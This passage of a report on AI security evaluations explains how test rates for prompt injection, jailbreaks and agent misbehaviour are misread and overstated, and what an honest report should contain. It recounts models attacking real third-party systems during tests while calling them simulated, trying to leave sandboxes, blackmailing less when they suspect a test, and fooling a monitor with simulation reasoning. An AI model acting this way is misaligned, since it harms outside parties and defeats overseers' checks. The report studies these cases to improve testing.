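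6.5% × s + 55.1% × (1 − s).

The rate is about 45% when s is 20% and about 16% when s is 80%. A new model that was better at spotting tests would therefore appear much safer than the old one, even if both behaved the same whenever they believed a situation was real.

The 55.1% isn't an estimate for real deployments either. The scenario was still artificial, and the model's belief about whether it was real wasn't randomly assigned. Whatever led the model to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely in that run.

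In 2026, after several Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic tested models in a simulated version of the situation, a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Out of 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it said the infrastructure was real but the people it met were bots or actors.

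The difference probably comes from the kind of test. In the office scenario, a model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well, whereas a model that believes a hacking exercise is only a simulation has a reason to think that an attack hurts nobody. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a simulated rate too low or too high, and testers can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

### When the stated belief doesn't match the behaviour

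Anthropic's first explanation for its incidents was roughly that the models attacked only what they sincerely believed to be fake. If true, this would be reassuring, because a real target would be safe as long as the model recognised it as real. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a real public site while repeatedly calling its environment simulated. Anthropic showed the outputs from that run one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled only three outputs that way, about 1%.

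Anthropic then restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan and varied the evidence that the target was real. With stronger signs that it was, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from about 11%. The model went ahead about 45% of the time in either case, so its stated doubts had little effect on what it did. When a line stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never took this route, although in 22% of those restarts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

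In October, AISI and Anthropic examined the July incident and found the model less responsive. AISI edited the summary of the model's progress to say that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. According to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate didn't fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried on.

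Restarts like these are good for finding causes, but their rates are easy to misread. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the July attack in 83% of restarts from a particular point, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. An agent had already reached that point on its way to the attack, so the 83% doesn't show how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in such tests. Only 9 of the 43 complete Mythos 5 runs in July contained any unsanctioned action.

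### How much the scenario matters

Anthropic ran two other simulations alongside the hacking exercise. In one, the models were given ordinary technical tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in. The other was a simplified version of a July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The table shows the share of runs with the behaviour that each simulation was designed to detect.

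| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 could look dangerous or perfectly safe depending on which column someone quoted. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worst in all of these replications, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did.

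Anthropic expects the rates in the hacking exercise to be higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the program running the simulation tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often deployed models face an impossible task or unclear permissions. The ranking of the models may depend on details of the simulation program.

Simulations can also miss a problem. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5, partly because none combined mixed signs of realism with a task that had no permitted solution. The zeros in the last column need the same caution, because they show only that the models didn't take one simplified path, on which Anthropic had deliberately made the technical steps easy.

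### Checking that a simulation is one

All of this assumes that testers are right to think their environment is simulated, but in 2026 several were wrong. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup error in an outside partner's test environment had given it access.

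Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these cases with AISI's July test, where the internet access was deliberate. AISI's testers knew the connection was real, and their mistake was failing to foresee how the agents would use it. In Anthropic's cases, anyone who read the test's description would have classed the targets as fictional, so before the review, a tester could have recorded a real break-in as a success in an exercise.

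Testers therefore have to check the isolation itself rather than rely on the prompt or the model's account of where it is. A second model reading the transcript may also be misled. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning about being in a simulation led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. It flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed.

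Network records are harder to explain away. AISI's security team discovered the July incident when it noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour. Since then, AISI has been adding real-time monitoring of evaluations, tighter network controls, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It has also been reviewing old tests, and had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

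### Why 3 in 141,006 is not a deployment rate

Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. Those numbers don't show that Claude breaks into real systems about once in 47,000 uses, and the count has already changed. Anthropic later discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

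| Numerator and denominator | Rate |
|---|---|
| 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs involved in those incidents, in 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 4 incidents in about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The apparent rate became about 2,500 times lower, even with another incident counted, because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts from other kinds of work, including training. The models hadn't become safer, and many of the added transcripts probably involved no opportunity to attack anyone.

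The smaller denominator is also wrong. Fortune (2026) describes the 141,006 as runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but the relevant runs are those in which it was trying to hack something, had a working connection and couldn't find the answer where it was supposed to look. If there were only 600 such runs (an invented figure), the six runs would make the rate 1%. The six weren't independent, because four of them were repeats of the same exercise and attacked the same company.

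Ordinary deployment differs from these tests in nearly every condition. Anthropic had told Claude to break into something, switched off the cyber safeguards, and let it work for about 10 to 34 hours, and few customers do any of these things. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It found that the classifiers from its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked all of the first three incidents, and that auto mode would have blocked two. Estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real deployments would require records from them rather than test transcripts.

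However, a company that uses an agent to test its own network can't rely on the low ratio. Such a company does ask for attacks, may use a model with looser safeguards, and may have connected it to the internet. Its risk could be closer to the invented 1% than to 1 in 47,000.

### Ability in a simulated network

Researchers also use simulations to measure what a model can do when told to attack. Evaluation awareness is less of a problem here, since a model that breaks into a realistic copy of a network has demonstrated the skill whether or not it believed the network was real. How well the result applies to real networks depends on how closely the copy resembles them.

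In December 2026, AISI reported results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The bound for zero successes also applies in reverse to zero failures, so 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network.

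This simulation also had a setup error. The models started with more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, so the results don't show that they could have got in from outside. No real system was in danger because internet access was off. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately in the next version.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further differences from a real company. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and a standard Windows protection was disabled. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. Most of these conditions made the attack easier. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. But he also noted,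 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

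## How do research findings become overstated claims?

Peter Haigh had good reason to warn against reading the Zero Energy result broadly. Security findings come with conditions, and people tend to drop some of them in summaries, headlines and advertisements. They usually leave the number unchanged, so the claim still looks accurate.

### Two headlines about browser agents

The Decoder's headline about Anthropic's browser test suggested that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection. The sentence in Anthropic's system card reporting zero successful attacks begins "With auto mode enabled", but the headline omits this condition and credits the model.

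This is misleading because, in the same table, older models did about as well as Opus 5 with auto mode on. By the headline's standard, Opus 4.8 had arguably solved the problem in May, when Anthropic reported no successful attacks on it in 129 environments with safeguards on and extended reasoning off. The July card lists one successful attack on the same model with the same reasoning setting.

The Decoder's headline omits the condition, but the article states it in the second paragraph. Only people who read just the headline are misled, but they probably include many of those who share the article.

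VentureBeat wrote of the earlier model that "Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged". According to the card, 31.5% of the injections the model viewed succeeded. The phrase "of the time" leaves out that denominator, so a reader could easily think that about a third of all browsing sessions were hijacked.

VentureBeat kept the most important condition, though it worded it ambiguously. Anthropic had switched the safeguards off for the test, but "before safeguards engaged" could also mean that they stepped in after attackers took over the agent. With the safeguards on, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, in 5 of the 129 environments, and VentureBeat's article also gives the 0.5% figure. Anyone who repeats the line without those last three words is describing an agent without safeguards, which no Claude Cowork customer can run.

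VentureBeat also wrote that the attacker "adapted in real time", which isn't quite right for Opus 4.8. The red-teamers developed their attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the other models, including Opus 4.8. Anthropic warns that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8, so an attacker who had adapted to that model might have succeeded more often.

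The Decoder's headline credits the bare model with a result for the protected product, and VentureBeat's headline, once shortened, blames the product for a result for the bare model.

### One competition, described as 100% and as 1.47%

In March and April 2025, before the contest that CAISI analysed, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held another public competition. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents built on 22 models misbehave in 44 specified ways, such as leaking a patient's records. About 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

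Gray Swan (2025) wrote in its summary of the competition results that the best model "held the line with a mere 1.47% attack success rate". The research paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), gives a "100% policy violation rate" for the same competition. Both figures are correct, and others are available.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1.47% | Successes per chat with the most robust model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning (1,613 of 110,089) |
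| 3.5% | Successes per chat with all 22 models, added up from Gray Swan's list (62,137 of 1,797,957) |
| 6.49% | Successes per chat with the least robust model, Llama 3.3 70B (4,951 of 76,228) |
| 27.1% | The paper's average for attacks hidden in outside content |
| 100% | Behaviours that somebody triggered at least once, on every model |

Alongside the 27.1%, the paper gives an average of 12.7% for all attacks, which is puzzling because no model's rate per chat was above 6.49%. That table must weight or count the attempts differently. It may average over behaviours, which would give easy behaviours more influence if participants spent most of their chats on the hard ones.

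A result of 100% was likely because the contest was so large. Participants held about 2,500 chats per behaviour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if each attempt had only a 0.3% chance of success, independent of the others, there would have been about a 98% chance that participants would trigger all 44 behaviours at least once.

Even so, the 100% isn't only a result of the crowd's size, because each of the five leading participants seems to have broken nearly everything alone. Each had 924 "unique breaks", which is exactly 44 behaviours times 21 models, so a unique break probably means one behaviour on one model. The 1.47% averages over everyone who took part, including beginners and experts who were still working out an attack. A company worried about a skilled and patient attacker should take the 100% seriously, but the rate per chat is the better measure of how an average attempt by this crowd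 fared.

The descriptions became stronger as they spread. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) said that agents "can completely compromise security". The summary published above the transcript turned this possibility into a general claim: he "demonstrates that AI agents completely fail security challenges". Zou himself gave the 100% figure together with a rate of one violation in 25 chats, and ended by saying that some recent models were making incredible progress.

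The paper's introduction overstates the work by calling it a survey of "real-world security risks". Every participant attacked simulated tools in a sandbox, and no real medical records leaked.

### Fifty prompts and "every single test"

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was in the news in January 2025 because the Chinese company had reportedly trained it at very low cost. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 with 50 harmful requests, chosen at random from the 400 in the public benchmark HarmBench, and ran an automatic jailbreaking program on each. The program found a jailbreak for all 50, so Cisco reported a 100% attack success rate.

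Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had "failed every single test". Futurism's headline said it had failed every security test, and Capacity Media ran a similar one, *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. SecurityWeek was more careful, naming the benchmark and explaining that Cisco had used 50 prompts from it.

The generalisation began with Cisco, which explained the 100% figure in its post by saying that no prompt "from the HarmBench set" had failed to get an affirmative answer. A reader would naturally take this to mean all 400 prompts. Statistically, the exaggeration is fairly small. If the sample was random, success on 50 out of 50 prompts makes it likely that the same program would have succeeded on at least 94% of the full set.

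The larger overstatement is describing a HarmBench result as a result on "every security test". HarmBench consists of requests that a model should refuse, so the test measured resistance to jailbreaks, not whether an attacker could hijack an agent or steal a user's data. The test used 50 harmful requests, and the program searched for a way to get each one answered. Fortune also described the test as "50 common 'jailbreak' prompts", which sounds like a fixed list of tricks. A model can fail this test and still refuse many of the same requests when a user asks directly.

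Cisco also tested other models, but the press reported their results unevenly. Capacity Media reported that OpenAI's o1 answered 26% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36%. Futurism also included Meta's Llama 3.1, at 96%. Each model received 50 requests, so Llama answered 48 and R1 answered all 50. Two equally weak models would differ by at least that much about half the time by chance. R1 was much weaker than o1, but the test can't show that it was weaker than Llama. A reader pointed out in a comment on Cisco's post that Llama and GPT-4o didn't do much better than R1 in Cisco's chart.

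The Llama result also weakens Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised the model's safety. Llama 3.1 405B, which nobody regarded as cheap to train, was almost equally easy to jailbreak. A test of finished models also can't establish whether the training methods were the cause.

The 2025 headlines about DeepSeek claimed more than a 50-prompt test could support, but later evidence also suggests that its models are highly vulnerable to attack. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's account of testing the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reports attack success rates of 98% to 100% in every domain tested. It also reports that a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged.

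### How 80% of ransomware became AI-driven

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) analysed 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. The paper's main figure was that groups that used AI were behind 80.83% of the attacks.

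This figure can be mistaken for a population rate because, unlike the laboratory tests, it has real attacks in the denominator. But the numerator includes every attack by the eight groups that the paper calls AI-enabled, whether or not AI was used in that attack. The 80.83% stands for 2,272 attacks, and the eight groups' totals, from 815 for LockBit down to 74 for Funksec, add up to exactly that number.

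The result therefore depends entirely on the labels. For four of the eight groups, including the two largest, the paper's list cites advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Gooding (2025), in a blog post for the security company Socket, found that none of the CISA advisories mentions AI. Those four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks. Excluding them would lower the figure to 20%, which would still count every attack by the other four groups.

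The wording changed within the paper and again in the press. Sivesind (2025) assured readers in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical", and TechRadar reversed the statistic in its title, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*.

| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| The paper's analysis | 80.83% of events "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" |
| The paper's executive summary | "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" |
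| Sivesind | 80.83% of incidents "were powered by artificial intelligence" |
| TechRadar's headline | "Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI" |

The analysis describes groups, while the other three statements describe attacks. TechRadar's version overstates the finding most, because it also implies that someone had checked the remaining 20% and found no AI. Rosenquist (2025) wrote that criminals had adopted AI faster than the industry predicted, but the paper has no comparable figure for earlier years that could support this.

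Specialists objected in the autumn. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said that he monitored many of the groups and that the claim about them was untrue. He also noted that the paper described Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as AI-driven. The paper's other examples include WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017 outbreaks that spread by exploiting known flaws in Windows. Techzine reports the more basic objection that nobody could tell how the researchers had determined that AI was involved.

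MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was being updated after recent reviews. It also changed the title of its own article about the research to the more neutral *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, and added an editor's note that references to the paper had been removed. Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The need to find a way to measure AI use is hard to reconcile with a figure given to two decimal places.

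The critics showed that the paper didn't support its 80% figure, but they didn't show that ransomware groups never use AI. The true share could be high or low. TechRadar and Techzine both cite Google's AI-generated search summary as further evidence against the figure, but that summary is no better a source than the paper's own claim.

### Superlatives without numbers

A company can also leave out the success rate. Suppose attacks on version 1 of the email assistant succeed 50% of the time and attacks on version 2 succeed 49% of the time. The company could truthfully call version 2 "our most secure assistant yet", and customers couldn't tell that it was still easy to attack.

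When Opus 5 came out, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The system card describes it more narrowly, as Anthropic's most robust "Opus-class" model to date. That qualifier matters because, without safeguards, Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in coding and browser use. Opus 5 did best in computer use and on Gray Swan's benchmark. Cherny's statement therefore holds on only some of the tests, though he pointed readers to the relevant section of the card.

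Google claimed "increased resistance" for Gemini 3 but gave no comparable figures for readers to check. A claim without numbers is safer for the company than a precise one, because no later test can contradict it unless the company has named the attacks and the earlier model.

### Who gains from which number

Developers benefit from low attack success rates because they want people to trust their models, while security companies benefit from high ones because they sell protection. In its post on DeepSeek, Cisco recommends third-party guardrails and compares its method to the one in its product, AI Defense. The ransomware paper urges companies to adopt AI in managing cyber risk, and half of its authors came from a company in that business. Gray Swan has both incentives. Several developers helped pay for its 2025 competition, and it sells security testing, which is easier to sell if every model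 can be broken.

News sites also have a motive to overstate findings, since "solved" and "failed every test" attract more readers than a percentage with three conditions. This may be why headlines overstate both the security and the vulnerability of AI systems, sometimes those of the same company.

A motive is a reason to check a number, but it doesn't show whether the number is wrong or in which direction. Gooding's criticism of the ransomware paper also appeared on a security vendor's blog. It is persuasive because CISA's advisories are public and anyone can search them for the word "AI". Anthropic published the 31.5% figure itself, against its apparent interest.

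Promotional material can also state the conditions of a test. In its post promoting the browser safeguards of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a short caption below the chart to describe the attacker and the denominator, and to note that each bar represented about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

Research on health news suggests that exaggeration often starts before a journalist gets involved. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the underlying studies and the resulting news stories. When a study had found only a correlation, 33% of the releases described it as a cause. News stories made the same exaggeration 81% of the time when the release did, compared with 18% when it didn't.

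The comparison is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Health research may also differ from AI security. But the DeepSeek and ransomware cases fit the pattern. Cisco wrote "the HarmBench set" when it meant 50 prompts, and the ransomware paper's own subtitle was *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*. Journalists who trusted the summary repeated the researchers' errors. The two browser headlines don't fit, because Anthropic's text included the conditions that the headlines left out.

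### What US law requires of advertisers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising. It considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A claim can be deceptive because it leaves out a condition. Under the FTC's substantiation rule, a company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that says tests prove its claim must have tests that prove it.

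The FTC has applied these rules to several companies that sell AI products. Its 2025 case against Workado is the most relevant to test rates. Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of only 53%, barely better than guessing. Workado had told customers that it developed the tool using a wide range of material, such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Under the settlement, Workado can't claim that such a tool is effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

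Evolv sells AI-based weapons scanners for the entrances of schools and stadiums. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had misrepresented how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. In one case a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. A single miss is weak evidence of the scanner's average performance, but it refutes a promise to detect all weapons. The settlement forbade unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

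Also in 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claims that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias and impossible to fool with a photo or video. The company had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces. According to the complaint, it used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. That training set resembles the attack collections that contain thousands of texts but only a few techniques.

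All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. None of the cases involved prompt injection, but the same reasoning would apply to it. If a developer advertised a browser agent as immune to prompt injection because no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios, it would be claiming more than its test could support. The test would support advertising the result itself, if the developer specified auto mode and the number of scenarios.

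The FTC's rules don't cover puffery, the legal term for vague praise that no reasonable customer would treat as a factual claim. "A new era of security" is probably puffery, but "least prompt injectable" probably isn't, because a test could refute it. Independent journalism isn't advertising, so the FTC couldn't act against The Decoder or VentureBeat for a headline.

### California and the European Union

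California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

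The law defines "catastrophic" narrowly. It covers risks such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim about the email assistant's resistance to malicious newsletters would normally fall outside the law, as would an exaggerated figure from a security vendor that doesn't develop frontier models. The law therefore applies to developers who understate catastrophic risks, and leaves ordinary security claims to general advertising law.

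The European Union has separate directives for advertising to consumers and to businesses. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects consumers, says that even factually correct information can be misleading if its overall presentation deceives the average consumer and affects a purchase. A factually correct advertisement that gave the 0% in large print and never mentioned auto mode could therefore be unlawful. The directive doesn't prohibit exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally.

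The Misleading and Comparative Advertising Directive protects businesses, which buy many of these products. It allows a company to compare itself with a competitor only if the comparison is objective and concerns features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. OpenAI would struggle to meet that standard if it advertised its 0.963 for connectors next to Anthropic's 31.5% for browsers, because the two numbers don't measure the same feature.

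National authorities and courts enforce these rules, and they can require an advertiser to produce evidence for its factual claims. Neither directive normally applies to a newspaper headline or an academic working paper. The directives would cover the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks only if a company used it to sell something.

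## What should an honest report of a security result contain?

Advertising law can penalise a misleading claim after it appears, but it doesn't specify what a tester should report. Several organisations have published reporting standards for AI evaluations that do. Most of these standards don't cover attacks on AI systems, and almost all are voluntary.

### What existing standards ask for

| Standard | Status | Binding? | Covers security tests of AI? |
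|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | No | Only automated benchmarks |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published, February 2026 | No | Not specifically, but its statistics apply to any benchmark |
| STREAM, version 1 | Published, August 2025 | No | No, only chemical and biological benchmarks |
| EU code of practice, model reports | Published, July 2025 | Voluntary, but based on binding duties in the AI Act | Only for the gravest risks |
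| AMTSO testing standard | In use since 2018 | No | No, only anti-malware products |

NIST AI 800-2 is the most general of these. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that CAISI (now called CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) released AI 800-2 as a first draft and took comments until the end of March. There seems to be no final version yet. The draft says evaluators should quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

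The draft covers automated tests such as AgentDojo but not tests in which human red-teamers revise their attacks, so it doesn't cover the browser test of Opus 5. NAAIMES also excludes red teaming, along with the interpretation of results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to add the variation between repeated runs and the severity of failures. Both matter for security. A developer can repair an email assistant that always falls for the same five newsletters, but will struggle with one that falls for a different five each week. The average failure rate may be the same for both assistants, and it counts a leaked lunch menu the same as leaked payroll data.

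NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the email assistant's 1.2% is an estimate for the same 50 scenarios, its standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. As an estimate for similar scenarios in general, the standard error is about 0.8, because a new set of 50 might contain no newsletter as vulnerable as the one that accounted for four of the six successes. Testers who report "1.2% ± 0.4" therefore have to state which quantity they mean. NIST demonstrated its methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks, none of which was a security test.

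*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed checklist, with 28 criteria in six groups. A model report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each. Many of the criteria are predictable, such as the exact model version, the active safeguards and the scoring method. Under the less common ones, developers should say what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. All of this information has to be in the model report itself, not in another paper. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the criteria to three model reports that predate the standard.

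STREAM has two limits as a model for security reports. McCaslin and colleagues warn that version 1 isn't sufficient for red teaming, which has its own methods. STREAM also covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer who fully describes a bad test can get full marks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a binding rule. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires providers of the most capable models to test them adversarially and document the tests. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report on systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and don't have to publish all of it. A developer would have reason to include a jailbreak that gets a model to help with such an attack, but probably not a hijacked email assistant. According to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, the code, California's SB 53 and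 New York's RAISE Act also require reports on the risks of models that developers use internally.

Makers and testers of antivirus software argued about unfair tests long before language models existed. Both belong to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which adopted a voluntary testing standard. Testers who follow it publish a plan before the test, notify the companies whose products they will test, and let those companies comment. AMTSO then checks whether the testers followed the standard. AI testers could also publish their plans in advance, so that they couldn't quietly change the number of attempts or drop a scenario after seeing an awkward result.

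The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting a technical specification on red teaming as part of their 42119 series on testing AI. It would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it. NIST intends its planned standard on AI testing to fit with the ISO/IEC documents. Two other NIST drafts from 2026 are relevant but don't fill the gap. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* describes templates for documenting models and datasets, and NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives a four-stage method for designing an assessment.

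### The contents of a report

None of these documents is a complete template for reporting a prompt injection or jailbreak result. The following list draws on their requirements and on common errors in security reports.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The claim, and whether it is an existence proof, a test rate or a population rate | Reading one successful attack as a frequency, or a test rate as the share of customers hijacked |
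| Model version and test date | Crediting a new version with an old version's result |
| Full configuration, including reasoning setting, system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards | Crediting the model with attacks that a filter blocked |
| Surface, such as email, browser or code | Applying a coding result to a browser agent |
| The attacker's access, knowledge and budget | Assuming that a system which resisted a casual attacker would resist a skilled one |
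| Source and diversity of the attacks | Counting 1,000 versions of one trick as 1,000 separate tests |
| Unit, and number of attempts | Comparing a rate per attempt with a rate per scenario |
| The judge and its error rates | Counting false alarms as successes, or overlooking real ones |
| Counts, with intervals | Ranking systems by a difference that chance could explain |
| Cost to ordinary use | Praising an assistant that is secure because it refuses to do anything |
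| Failed and excluded runs | Changing the rate by choosing which runs to keep |
| Who tested and who paid | Taking a company's claim about its own product for an independent finding |
| What the result doesn't cover | Assuming that untested attacks would also fail |

The claim should come with a threshold that the testers chose in advance. Under STREAM, a report should state which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether the evaluators decided this before or after the test. The maker of the email assistant could write beforehand, "If attacks succeed in more than 2 of the 50 scenarios, we will delay the release." If the maker set the limit only after seeing attacks succeed in 3 scenarios, it might be tempted to choose 5 to avoid a delay.

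A report often needs to cover more than one attacker budget. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a curve that shows how many goals attackers reach as the number of attempts grows. A company could then find the success rate for one attempt or for fifty, depending on which attacker it is worried about. They also want testers to record the number of parallel searches, the stopping rule and any calls to helper models, because two attacks with the same number of attempts can need very different amounts of computation.

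Testers should also say whether they used the judge to build the attacks. An automated attacker that revises its text until a judge marks it as a success will find some texts that work and others that the judge wrongly marks as successes. If the same judge then produces the final score, as in part of Nguyen and colleagues' study, it will count both kinds as successes. A different judge for the final score would catch at least some of the errors.

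Performance on ordinary tasks should be measured in the same configuration as the attack test. Suppose turning on the email assistant's mail filter cuts the attack success rate from 5% to zero, but also cuts the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completes from 94% to 71%. Many customers would switch the filter off, and the zero would then no longer apply to them. If the maker reported the 94% alongside the zero, it would mislead readers, because neither filter setting achieves both results.

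Excluded runs can matter more than statistical error. In the email assistant's test, 6 of 500 attempts succeeded. Suppose that 40 of the other 494 had crashed. Counting the crashes as failed attacks gives a rate of 1.2%, and dropping them gives 1.3%. But if every crashed run would have ended in a breach, the rate would be 9.2%. That extreme is unlikely, but readers can only judge how unlikely if they know about the crashes and their causes. A crash while the mailbox was loading is not evidence about security, but one just after the assistant opened the malicious newsletter is worth investigating.

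Stating who ran the test and who paid for it doesn't settle whether a figure is right, but it helps readers judge how independent the result is. Evaluation Cards, a project that collects published evaluations from many organisations, advises policymakers to treat a company's benchmark score as "a claim, not an audited fact", and it separates developers' own results from those of third parties.

### The Opus 5 browser result, filled in

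The table applies the list to the result for Opus 5 with auto mode on. Some of the missing details may be in other parts of the system card or in Anthropic's records, but they don't accompany the browser result.

| Item | Given | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A test rate, with no successful attempts | Any threshold chosen in advance |
| Version and date | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Dates of the runs |
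| Configuration | Claude Cowork with auto mode on | A result with the probes alone |
| Surface | Web pages in a browser | How many scenarios involve each kind of site or task |
| Attacker | Professional red-teamers, 10 attempts per scenario | Hours spent, and whether they could revise attacks with auto mode on |
| Attacks | Written by people, in environments kept out of training | Number of different techniques |
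| Unit | Both attempts and scenarios | Nothing |
| Judge | A program that checks the state of the environment | Its error rates |
| Counts | 0 of 129 scenarios | An interval, and exact counts of successful attempts in the comparison without safeguards |
| Ordinary use | Nothing specific to this test | How often auto mode blocks or interrupts legitimate tasks |
| Excluded runs | Nothing | Number of crashed or discarded runs |
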